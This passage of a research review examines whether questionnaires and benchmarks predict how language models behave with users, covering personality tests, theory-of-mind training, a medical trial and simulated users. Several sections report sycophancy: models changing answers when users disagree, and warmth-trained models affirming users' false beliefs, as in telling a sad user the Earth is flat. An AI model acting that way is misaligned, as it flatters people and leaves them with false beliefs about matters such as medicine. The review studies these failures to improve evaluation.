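Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) that this structure does not carry over to models. Yang, Miao and colleagues summarize that study in *ActTraitBench* (2026), reporting that models often agreed with statements that contradict each other. This tendency to agree can make the usual reliability statistics misleading. If a model is more inclined to agree under some prompts than others, its answers to "I am talkative" and "I am outgoing" will rise and fall together even if it has no extraversion.

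A related requirement is measurement invariance, which *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) defines as follows:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the trait, y is a particular level of it, and g is the respondent's group. If the equation holds, respondents with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If a model rejects "I make friends easily" because it has no friends to make, its low score means something different from a person's low score. According to the paper, a failure of invariance means either that the test is flawed or that personality works differently in models, if models have a personality at all.

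This does not directly contradict the results for GPT-4o. Serapio-García and colleagues mainly correlated total scores for each trait, and psychologists had already decided which items count towards which total. Two totals can correlate even if the model's answers to the items do not cluster into those groups. A score with an unclear meaning could also be useful for prediction, like Cronbach and Meehl's test X.

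### Coherent profiles and unrelated choices

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether such scores predict behaviour. Training in following instructions had made the models' profiles more stable, reducing variation in Big Five scores by 40 per cent. It had also made the relations between traits more like those in people. The team then gave 12 trained models, from small versions of Qwen and Llama to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four kinds of task:

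- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earn points and others lose them.
- **Implicit bias:** the model pairs names associated with different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** the model answers factual questions and says how confident it is, first when answering and again on review.
- **Sycophancy** (going along with a user's opinion): the model answers a moral dilemma alone, then again after a user has taken the opposite view.

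About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of these ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. If nothing were related, about 5 per cent of the links should have been significant at the usual threshold, so the models' answers may contain some information about behaviour. But someone who interpreted them like a person's answers would be wrong about the direction almost as often as right. The larger models did somewhat better, although only Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, at 82 per cent, was reliably above chance.

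Telling a model to be agreeable had a similar result. Han and colleagues could easily tell from the questionnaire scores which runs had received the instruction, but the sycophancy scores were only a weak and inconsistent indication. When they told models to show self-control, risk-taking in the card game did not reliably indicate which runs had received the instruction.

The tasks may have been a poor match for the traits, since an agreeable person need not change her mind about a moral dilemma because somebody disagrees. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by testing their scenarios on people first. They kept 11 scenarios in which people's choices correlated with their questionnaire scores, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54. Some of these correlations are probably too high, because the team rewrote or replaced scenarios that failed and tested the final set on only 47 or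 94 people.

They then gave the scenarios to 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. Most described themselves as calmer than their choices suggested. On a scale from 1 to 5, GLM-5 rated itself 1.08 for neuroticism, but its choices scored 3.39. The people averaged 2.82 in their self-ratings and 2.89 in their choices.

The study's main measure is the average squared difference between the two kinds of score. It is a poor guide to whether one score predicts the other, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The small Qwen3-1.7B model had the smallest gap, 0.189 compared with 0.445 for people, because most of its scores of both kinds were near the middle of the scale. For prediction, it matters more whether models that report more of a trait also show more of it. Across the 14 models, the correlation calculated from the published averages is about 0.45 for conscientiousness, −0.42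 for neuroticism and between −0.17 and 0.08 for the other three traits. With so few models, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero, and their average is almost exactly zero.

### Whether human traits are the wrong vocabulary

These failures may be due more to the choice of traits than to the use of self-report. Psychologists developed the Big Five to describe how people differ, and language models may differ in other ways, such as how readily they refuse requests or add disclaimers. If so, a questionnaire about those habits might predict behaviour much better.

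For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits that researchers had already observed in language models. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 items that used a simple agreement scale produced five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The groups were highly reliable and did not match the Big Five.

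The behavioural data were 2,500 replies, five from each of the 25 models to each of 20 ordinary user requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three other language models rated all 2,500. The table gives correlations across the 25 models and the reliability of the human ratings.

| Habit | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
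|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and model judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' own descriptions had almost no relation to what people saw (average 0.09, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

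Verbosity is a partial exception. Because the questionnaire scores are so consistent, the highest correlation the human ratings allow is √0.31, or about 0.56. The observed 0.40 is about 71 per cent of that, so the real relation may be fairly strong. But with 25 models, the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so there may also be no relation. Models that called themselves verbose did not clearly write more words (r = 0.12). Contreras suggests that their self-reports instead track how much unrequested material people notice in a reply.

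Poor ratings cannot explain the result for guardedness. The ceiling on that correlation is √0.62, or about 0.79, but the observed correlation is slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Observers can evidently see differences between the models that the models' self-descriptions don't reflect.

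The study therefore makes the first explanation much less likely, at least as the main one. It does not rule it out for every habit, because the intervals for single habits are wide and one researcher chose what the items covered. Self-reports also disagreed across question formats. The questionnaire used both simple statements and short scenarios with four possible answers, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (r = −0.07). A person might call herself patient and then choose the impatient answer to a question about a queue, but one would expect at least some agreement between the formats.

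Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, offer a reason why answers can agree so well within a questionnaire and still predict so little about what models do. Many items make it obvious what they measure. For example, a model can recognize from the word "forgiving" that an item measures agreeableness, and then give whatever answer suits a helpful assistant. When asked which trait or value an item measured, models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 on standard questionnaires, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.09 on realistic exchanges between users and assistants.

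The team then rewrote the items to remove such clues. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of somebody who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. In the Big Five inventory, the trait an item was meant to measure explained 49 per cent of the variation in answers before the rewrite and 24 per cent after it. For a questionnaire about values, the drop was smaller and less certain, from 53 to 43 per cent. So the models' consistency depends at least partly on those clues. The study covered eight open models, and the rewritten items may have been harder to understand, which would also make answers less consistent.

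### Whether the questions are too general

The second explanation is that the questions are too broad. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in people, a trait such as extraversion seldom correlates above about 0.20 with one particular act. Answers to questions about a person's intention to do a specific thing in a specific situation correlate with that act at about 0.47. This approach comes from the theory of planned behaviour. An item about the card game might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully, instead of whether it is generally cautious.

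They gave both kinds of question to 11 models, using the same four kinds of task as the earlier study. For each model, they varied settings such as the system prompt and the randomness of its answers, then correlated its self-reports with its behaviour across about 54 runs. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty tasks. The most strongly correlated Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks.

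That seems to support the second explanation, but the model's questionnaire answers were still in the conversation when it did the task. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's behaviour matched between the two arrangements.

| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
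|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was in a different conversation. The self-reports stayed fairly similar across the two arrangements (r = 0.59), so mainly the behaviour changed. In a single conversation, models tended to adopt the policy the questionnaire had just asked them to evaluate, such as holding on to one's own view. The high correlation in that arrangement therefore came largely from the questions influencing the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

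Implicit bias hardly changed between the two arrangements, probably because it comes from training rather than the conversation. The link between self-report and behaviour therefore remained, but it was negative. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

The scoring may explain some of the negative correlation and the nearly perfect stability. Each task had two opposite policies, and the researchers adjusted the sign of the behaviour score to match the policy. If a model's answers were always equally stereotyped, but it endorsed the unbiased policy more strongly than its opposite, its behaviour score would switch sign with the policy and could produce both results.

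Specific questions worked best for honesty, where most of the correlation remained. Even so, when the researchers pooled the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour. For Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, the one success in the earlier study, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Giving a model a questionnaire in one conversation and observing its behavior in another is arguably a harsher test than people face, because a person remembers filling in the questionnaire. It is still the right test for most practical purposes, because developers give a model questionnaires before release and users then talk to it in conversations that don't include the answers.

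Keeping a model's self-description in view may be a practical way to bring its behaviour closer to its self-report. Yang and colleagues had models state their personality, identify which traits a situation called on, and plan a consistent response before choosing. The gap between self-report and behaviour fell by 21 per cent on average across 13 models, and reminding models of their assigned personality also helped. However, these prompts change how a model behaves, so they do not make the original questionnaire a better predictor of what the model does without them.

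*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, February 2026) also brings the questions and the behaviour closer together, by building dilemmas from questionnaire items about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. It first rewords the items as recommendations, so that "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" becomes a recommendation that people do this. From 155 such statements, it produces 2,262 short dilemmas in which a user chooses between an action that follows the recommendation and one that goes against it. Three people checked that each dilemma fitted its statement, and ten others chose the action they preferred.

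The team asked 25 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, how much they agreed with the statements, and then had them advise the users. For this comparison, they used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so that a model's advice would reflect its own leaning rather than an obvious right answer. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-reports also did not reliably show which models would recommend more empathetic or more assertive actions.

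The first finding is less striking than it sounds, because a model can sensibly agree that people should think before acting and still recommend acting quickly in a dilemma with good reasons on both sides. The midpoint of an agreement scale also doesn't naturally correspond to recommending an action half the time. The finding about differences between models avoids both problems and is better evidence against self-report, although the researchers present it in charts without correlations. Because the statements and dilemmas were so closely matched, overly general questions are unlikely to fully explain the results.

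### Stated values and moral judgements

The same problem is more serious for moral questions. A model that calls a broken promise wrong on a benchmark such as ETHICS may still help someone break one.

Song and colleagues also gave their eight models questionnaires about ten values, such as benevolence and power. They then measured how likely each model was to produce ready-made replies to real user requests. People had earlier said how well these replies matched their own thinking, which allowed researchers to link the replies to values. A model's values ranked similarly on two versions of the questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.74. The questionnaire results correlated much less with the probabilities of the replies, at 0.31 and 0.28.

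A comparison with human data on the same materials makes this more convincing. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods can agree, at least when people are the respondents. However, people rated how much each reply resembled their own thinking, which is closer to a questionnaire than the measure used for models, the probability that the model writes the reply.

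Two other studies had similar results. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), cited by Taubenfeld and colleagues, compared models' stated values with the actions they chose in different cultural settings and found discrepancies. Jung and colleagues, cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, studied tests for sexism, racism and morality and found that the scores had a weak or even negative relation to behaviour in more realistic tasks.

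The sycophancy task is also relevant to moral judgement because it tests whether a model keeps its answer to a dilemma when a user disagrees. Changing an answer isn't necessarily a moral failure, since none of the dilemmas had an objectively correct answer and reconsidering after hearing another view can be reasonable. The task measures how steady a model's judgement is but doesn't test whether the model acts on it.

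A more direct test would ask a model whether something is wrong and then, in a separate conversation, give it a task that gives it a reason to do that thing. For example, a researcher could ask whether a seller should hide a cancellation fee, then ask the model to write a sales page for a gym that would prefer not to mention its own. A model that condemns hiding the fee and then leaves it out has failed to apply its own judgement. If the model mentions the fee only after being told that this is an ethics test, the result is weak evidence of what it will do for customers.

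### How far to trust model judges

Much of this research uses language models to score behaviour, because human raters are slow and expensive. Contreras found that models' self-reports of responsiveness, a broad measure of being a good assistant, correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. This is a reason for caution, because a developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would think it worked.

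One possible explanation is that judges and self-reports share an idea of good assistance that people do not share. If a single quality, such as actual responsiveness, lay behind all three measures, then the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least as high as the product of the other two:

0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31

The observed 0.18 is lower, which suggests that self-reports and judges have something extra in common. Length and formatting don't seem to account for it, since the correlation between self-reports and judges remained after Contreras adjusted for both. But with only 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.042), and Contreras did not correct for multiple testing. If he had compared five habits in this way and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one result this strong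 would have been about 20 per cent.

The same data also give some support to model judges, which agreed with people on most habits nearly as well as the noise in the human ratings allowed. For guardedness, the correlation between people and judges was 0.63, and the maximum possible given that noise was 0.79, a ratio of 0.80. The ratio was 0.78 for boldness, 0.86 for responsiveness and 0.95 for verbosity, but only 0.45 for deference.

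Judges can show high agreement and still be biased. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A company that used these judges to train a less verbose assistant might get shorter replies that people find just as padded.

Judges seem safest when the task is narrow and people have checked the results. In the advice study, the judge only had to label which of two actions a reply recommended, and its labels matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they reviewed. Yang and colleagues gave their judge a detailed scoring guide and compared its scores with those of four people on 200 responses. Its score equalled the people's median 64 per cent of the time and was within one point of it 98.5 per cent of the time. Neither check shows that a judge would do well on a quality as vague as "empathetic", for which people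 may not agree on a scoring guide.

### Laboratory tasks as a stand-in for use

Nearly all the behaviour in these studies comes from laboratory tasks, such as turning over 32 cards, that people don't ask assistants to do. The advice study used realistic questions, but its instructions limited replies to two sentences and forbade recommending both options. Without those instructions, most models often hedged, which is probably what many users see. Contreras came closest to ordinary use, since models replied freely to natural requests, but outside raters judged single replies and no user continued the conversation.

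This limits the negative results as well as the positive ones. If a questionnaire fails to predict behaviour in the card game, the problem may be the game, because a task that measures risk-taking in people may not measure it in a model. Tasks need measurement invariance as much as questionnaires do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own scenarios, which they chose because they worked for people. A questionnaire that fails to predict behaviour in laboratory tasks could in principle still predict something useful, such as how often an assistant gives way when a user insists on a mistaken belief about a medicine.

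So far, though, failures to predict behaviour have occurred with questions about human traits, with questions about habits specific to models, and with questions matched closely to the behaviour. Behaviour was measured in games, written advice and free replies, so one bad task cannot explain all the failures. Anyone who wants to use a questionnaire to choose a chatbot for vulnerable users would therefore have to show that it predicts how chatbots treat such users.

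## Experiments that change the model, and trials with users

Correlations across models are hard to interpret, because models with different scores usually also differ in size, training and much else. A researcher can avoid this problem by changing a single model and measuring its benchmark score and its behaviour with users before and after the change. If the benchmark measures an ability that matters in use, a change that improves the ability should improve both, and a change that harms users in a way the benchmark is meant to cover should lower the score. Such an experiment comes closer than a correlation to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for.

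Neither prediction is certain to hold. A technique may raise a model's theory-of-mind score without improving its theory of mind, just as a pupil can get a better mark by memorising past papers without learning much. The benchmark may still be a good measure of models that weren't trained this way, as the examination may be for pupils who didn't cram. If the score rises and users see no difference, either the benchmark measures nothing that matters to them or the technique only taught the model to pass it. Only the first would be a fault in the benchmark, but in both cases the higher score would mislead a buyer.

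### Raising theory-of-mind scores

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, modified GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with four techniques that other researchers had developed to improve theory of mind. Two are prompts. "Foresee and Reflect" tells the model to work out what the user wants to achieve and what they will probably ask next. "Perspective taking" tells it to consider what the user already knows and may have misunderstood. The other two train the model further on stories like Sally's, either by showing it correct answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding it for good ones (reinforcement learning). The team could not apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, so they compared seven modified models with the two originals.

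They first checked the modified models on two established story tests, Hi-ToM and ToMi, rewritten in the first person. On Hi-ToM, GPT-4o rose from 49.0 per cent to between 50.7 and 52.0. With 1,200 questions, some of that gain could be chance. On ToMi, perspective taking slightly lowered both models' scores, while reinforcement learning raised Llama's from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent.

The table shows the Hi-ToM scores beside the results of the interactive tests. The ChatBench column gives accuracy on mathematics, physics and moral questions that a user tries to answer with the model's help. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) introduced this format. The next two columns give average ratings for emotional support. The last column gives the average rank people gave each version's replies, so lower is better.

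| Version | Hi-ToM | ChatBench | Support: MentalChat16K | Support: ESC | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original | 49.0% | 83.2% | 7.37 | 7.36 | 2.53 of 4 |
| Foresee and Reflect | 50.7% | 83.4% | 7.58 | 7.54 | 2.48 |
| Perspective taking | 51.3% | 82.6% | 7.58 | 7.42 | 2.43 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.0% | 83.3% | 7.40 | 7.47 | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 33.5% | 71.4% | 7.37 | 7.45 | 3.09 of 5 |
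| Foresee and Reflect | 38.8% | 71.0% | 7.39 | 7.50 | 2.97 |
| Perspective taking | 37.5% | 69.9% | 7.49 | 7.53 | 2.88 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.1% | 69.6% | 7.36 | 7.39 | 2.98 |
| Reinforcement learning | not given | 70.8% | 7.38 | 7.39 | 3.08 |

No technique produced a statistically significant improvement on the tasks with a definite goal, which were ChatBench questions, document editing and coding, all with simulated users. The most promising result was on moral questions, where the Foresee and Reflect prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.2 to 80.5 per cent (p = 0.06) but lowered Llama's from 72.3 to 67.6. The only significant change was a drop of 6.6 points in physics for the fine-tuned Llama, and chance alone could easily produce one such result in 35 comparisons. The coding test had only 100 problems, so it could reliably detect an improvement only if the pass rate rose by about 15 to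 20 points.

For emotional support, the team rated replies on seven qualities, including listening, empathy, safety and ethical conduct. GPT-4o's average showed small but significant gains with both prompts on the first set of conversations and with all three techniques on the second, though not every quality improved. Llama's average rose with perspective taking, but both kinds of training lowered its ratings for ethical conduct. Reinforcement learning lowered that rating the most, from 5.92 to 5.52 on the second set.

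The prompts may have helped for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Foresee and Reflect includes instructions to think about the user's needs and to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone". The tone instruction alone would probably raise ratings for emotional support. A control prompt with only the tone instruction would have separated the two effects.

Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people. Each chose a personal problem, such as a breakup or poor sleep, and discussed it over three rounds. In every round they ranked anonymous replies from all the versions of one model, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. All but one of the modified versions had a slightly better average rank than the original, but participants hardly agreed. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.015 for GPT-4o's versions and 0.004 for Llama's.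 The team had planned the study to detect a W of 0.10, so it could have missed a smaller shared preference. Because each conversation could mix replies from several versions, the study also can't show whether any one version would support a person better over a whole conversation.

The participants' comments may be more useful than their rankings. They describe two failures of functional theory of mind. Some participants complained that the models "just jump into solutions" without asking about their situation, and others thought it was overkill to recommend a crisis line to somebody who had only mentioned feeling down.

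The experiment is weaker evidence against theory-of-mind benchmarks than it first appears. GPT-4o's story scores barely changed, so even a perfectly valid benchmark would have predicted little change for users. Llama after reinforcement learning is the most informative case. Its ToMi score rose by 20 points, but it did no better on ChatBench, its ethical conduct got worse, and people ranked its replies first only 11.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. This is what one would expect of a model that had learned to answer questions about stories and little else. Both models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models that reason at length before they reply.

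### Training models to sound warm

The other prediction was that the scores should reflect harm to users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewrites. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

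The researchers then asked the original and warm models factual questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some messages the user also expressed a feeling, a mistaken belief or both. In the paper's illustration, a user says she feels down, asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that she thinks it is. The original model corrects her, and the warm one tells her she is right.

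| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the averages are lower. An average of 7.4 points is still large compared with the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4 to 35 per cent.

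The study's controls provide fairly convincing evidence that warmth caused the errors. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Fine-tuning might also harm a model regardless of style, so the team trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. GPT-4o may have softened some facts while making the replies warmer, and the researchers compared only 50 rewrites with the original replies. But instructing models to be warm, without training them on rewritten replies, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently.

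The warm models still scored about the same as the originals on three standard benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems; and AdvBench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these three tests would have concluded that the training was harmless.

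None of the three benchmarks was meant to detect whether a model corrects a sad user's mistake, so missing this change does not make them invalid measures of what they do test. The errors also appeared on four other sets of benchmark questions, even when the user added nothing to the question. The study therefore shows that benchmarks can detect this serious harm, but that a developer who chooses the wrong ones can miss it. It is unclear why some benchmarks revealed the errors and others did not. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that open-ended answers matter, but GSM8K also requires written answers and its scores held up.

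Their main results include no test of empathy or theory of mind, although the warm models would be a good way to try one out. An empathy benchmark that scores how understanding a reply sounds would probably give the warm models higher marks, since they were trained to use caring and validating language. If it did, the score would rise as the model became more likely to leave a worried person with a false belief about her medicine. That would be a failure of the test if empathy includes concern for a person's interests. Running an existing empathy benchmark on both versions of each model would take little work.

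The messages in these conversations were benchmark questions with a sentence or two added, and no users took part. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that people may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question in this way.

### A medical trial with the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the conversations date from August to October 2024. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

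Participants read medical scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran another version in which a language model played the patient.

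| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high.

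A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, although the models named one about 95 per cent of the time when given the whole scenario. This difference accounts for about 26 points of the 60-point gap between the models alone and people using them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The other 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants picked the correct ones little more often than they would have by chance.

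Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing examinations. For a given model and scenario, the MedQA score was largely unrelated to how well the model's users did. In several cases the model scored above 80 per cent and its users below 20. However, these comparisons cover only three models, with ten scenarios each. Buyers mostly use benchmarks to choose between models, and three models are too few to show whether the one with the best MedQA score helps people most.

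The trial tests benchmarks of medical knowledge, and the researchers gave the models no test of theory of mind or empathy. It is still relevant to social benchmarks because it shows what a conversation requires beyond knowledge. A model given the full scenario needs only some medical knowledge. With a user, it also has to detect that she hasn't said how suddenly the headache began, ask her, and make sure she understands which of its suggestions is urgent. Like the licensing questions, false-belief stories supply all the information needed to answer. They may well miss the same failures, but the trial does not show this directly.

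The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might panic and describe them worse. Newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too.

### The same questions with and without a user

ChatBench makes a closer comparison, because the model alone and the person using it answer the same questions. Chang and colleagues took 396 questions from MMLU, including a set on moral judgement. In the main study, 650 people chatted with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B about the questions and earned ten cents for every correct answer. The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times without a user.

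Part of the gap between benchmark and use came from the answer format. When the models could reply only with a letter, as in many published evaluations, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 points on average. When the models could answer freely and another model extracted the answer, the difference fell to 10 points. Benchmark makers can therefore remove about half of this gap without recruiting participants, by letting models answer freely.

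The rest depends on what users do. Only 34 per cent of conversations matched the benchmark setup, with the user entering the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Across questions, the model's accuracy in free text correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would be between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two differed only by chance. GPT-4o alone beat Llama by 25 points, but its users beat Llama's by only 9, or by 5 if they had first tried the question themselves.

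Using a model still helped people more than it harmed them. People who first answered alone and then used a model corrected 54 per cent of their wrong answers and changed 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones.

On the moral questions, which ask whether the narrators of two short stories did something clearly wrong, GPT-4o's own accuracy was close to that of its users, while Llama's differed significantly. Whether a moral benchmark predicts performance with users may therefore depend on the model, even when the questions are identical. The study does not test moral advice, because each question has a correct answer and the participant has no personal stake in it.

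Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that people using it got wrong. It had given the right answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations. In another 43 per cent it gave no clear answer, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out something essential. A model better at working out what people mean should have done better in these conversations, so one can't dismiss the lack of improvement in Gong and colleagues' experiment on the grounds that mathematics requires no theory of mind. One of their simulated users typed only "slapped a bug off", and the replies included advice on repellents and window screens. The message probably came from the moral questions, in which case the user wanted to know whether slapping the bug was wrong.

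### Simulated users

Trials with people are expensive because detecting a small improvement takes many conversations. A researcher needs about 1,500 conversations with each version of a model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 60 to 65 per cent. The medical trial had 600 responses in each group. Many researchers therefore have a language model play the user, which lets them repeat a test quickly and in identical conditions.

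Chang and colleagues tested how well this works by building a simulated user from GPT-4o and comparing its results with real people's. The table shows how closely four measures tracked people's accuracy across questions left out of the simulator's training.

| Measure | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
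| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator predicted people's results less well than the model's free-text answers did with no user involved. It made too few mistakes and so greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training on real conversations helped, but for Llama the trained simulator was only 0.04 better than the free-text answers. Its training data came from people doing the same kind of task with the same two models, so these figures may not carry over to other uses.

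Gong and colleagues did not test their goal-oriented tasks on people because they considered the simulations already validated, and they cite ChatBench as one of the two benchmarks they used. A best correlation of 0.65 does not justify that much confidence.

The medical trial gives another reason for caution about simulated users. Simulated patients chose the right action 57.3 per cent of the time, almost the same as the models alone and at least 13 percentage points more often than people. Testing with simulated patients therefore revealed none of the loss of accuracy that occurred when people used the models to choose an action, and a little over half of the loss in naming a condition. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

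An interactive test should show how a model copes with people who leave things out, misunderstand its advice or hold false beliefs. A simulated user can defeat this purpose because it is itself a language model and has usually read the whole scenario. In the example of the woman whose slides a colleague has moved, a researcher might tell the simulator that the slides are now in a shared folder and that the woman doesn't know this. The simulator could then give too much away by writing, "I think my slides are on my desktop, but could someone have moved them?" The assistant would then only have to answer a question about a false belief, as in a Sally story, instead of noticing the mistake by itself, so the test would have the same fault as the benchmark it was meant to improve on.

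Leaving the move out of the instructions would prevent this leak, but simulators tend to volunteer too much information in general. In a customer-service example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated customer gives her phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent never has to gather it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

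A researcher can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. These results all come from customer service, and there is no obvious reason to expect simulators to imitate a grieving person better than a dissatisfied shopper.

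Simulators may still be good enough to rank assistants. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did on mathematics tutoring and document creation. A simulator that inflates every assistant's score by the same amount will not change their order.

Simulated users may be more generous to some agents than to others, however. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three suites of checks run on the simulator detected the bias. A similar bias could arise by accident, since language models sometimes favour their own output when they act as judges. If a developer uses its own model to play the user, this bias might make its own assistant rank as the most empathetic.

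A simulated user can seem realistic and still reveal too much or accept advice too readily. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose Claude Sonnet 5 as its simulated user from six models after five in-house experts rated how realistic each one's behaviour was. The medical trial used a more demanding check. It had people and simulators consult the same models about the same problems, then compared the outcomes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends keeping simulators for fast, broad comparisons and testing any claim about real users with people. By that standard, a company that says new training has made its chatbot more empathetic would need to have people talk to both the old and new versions.

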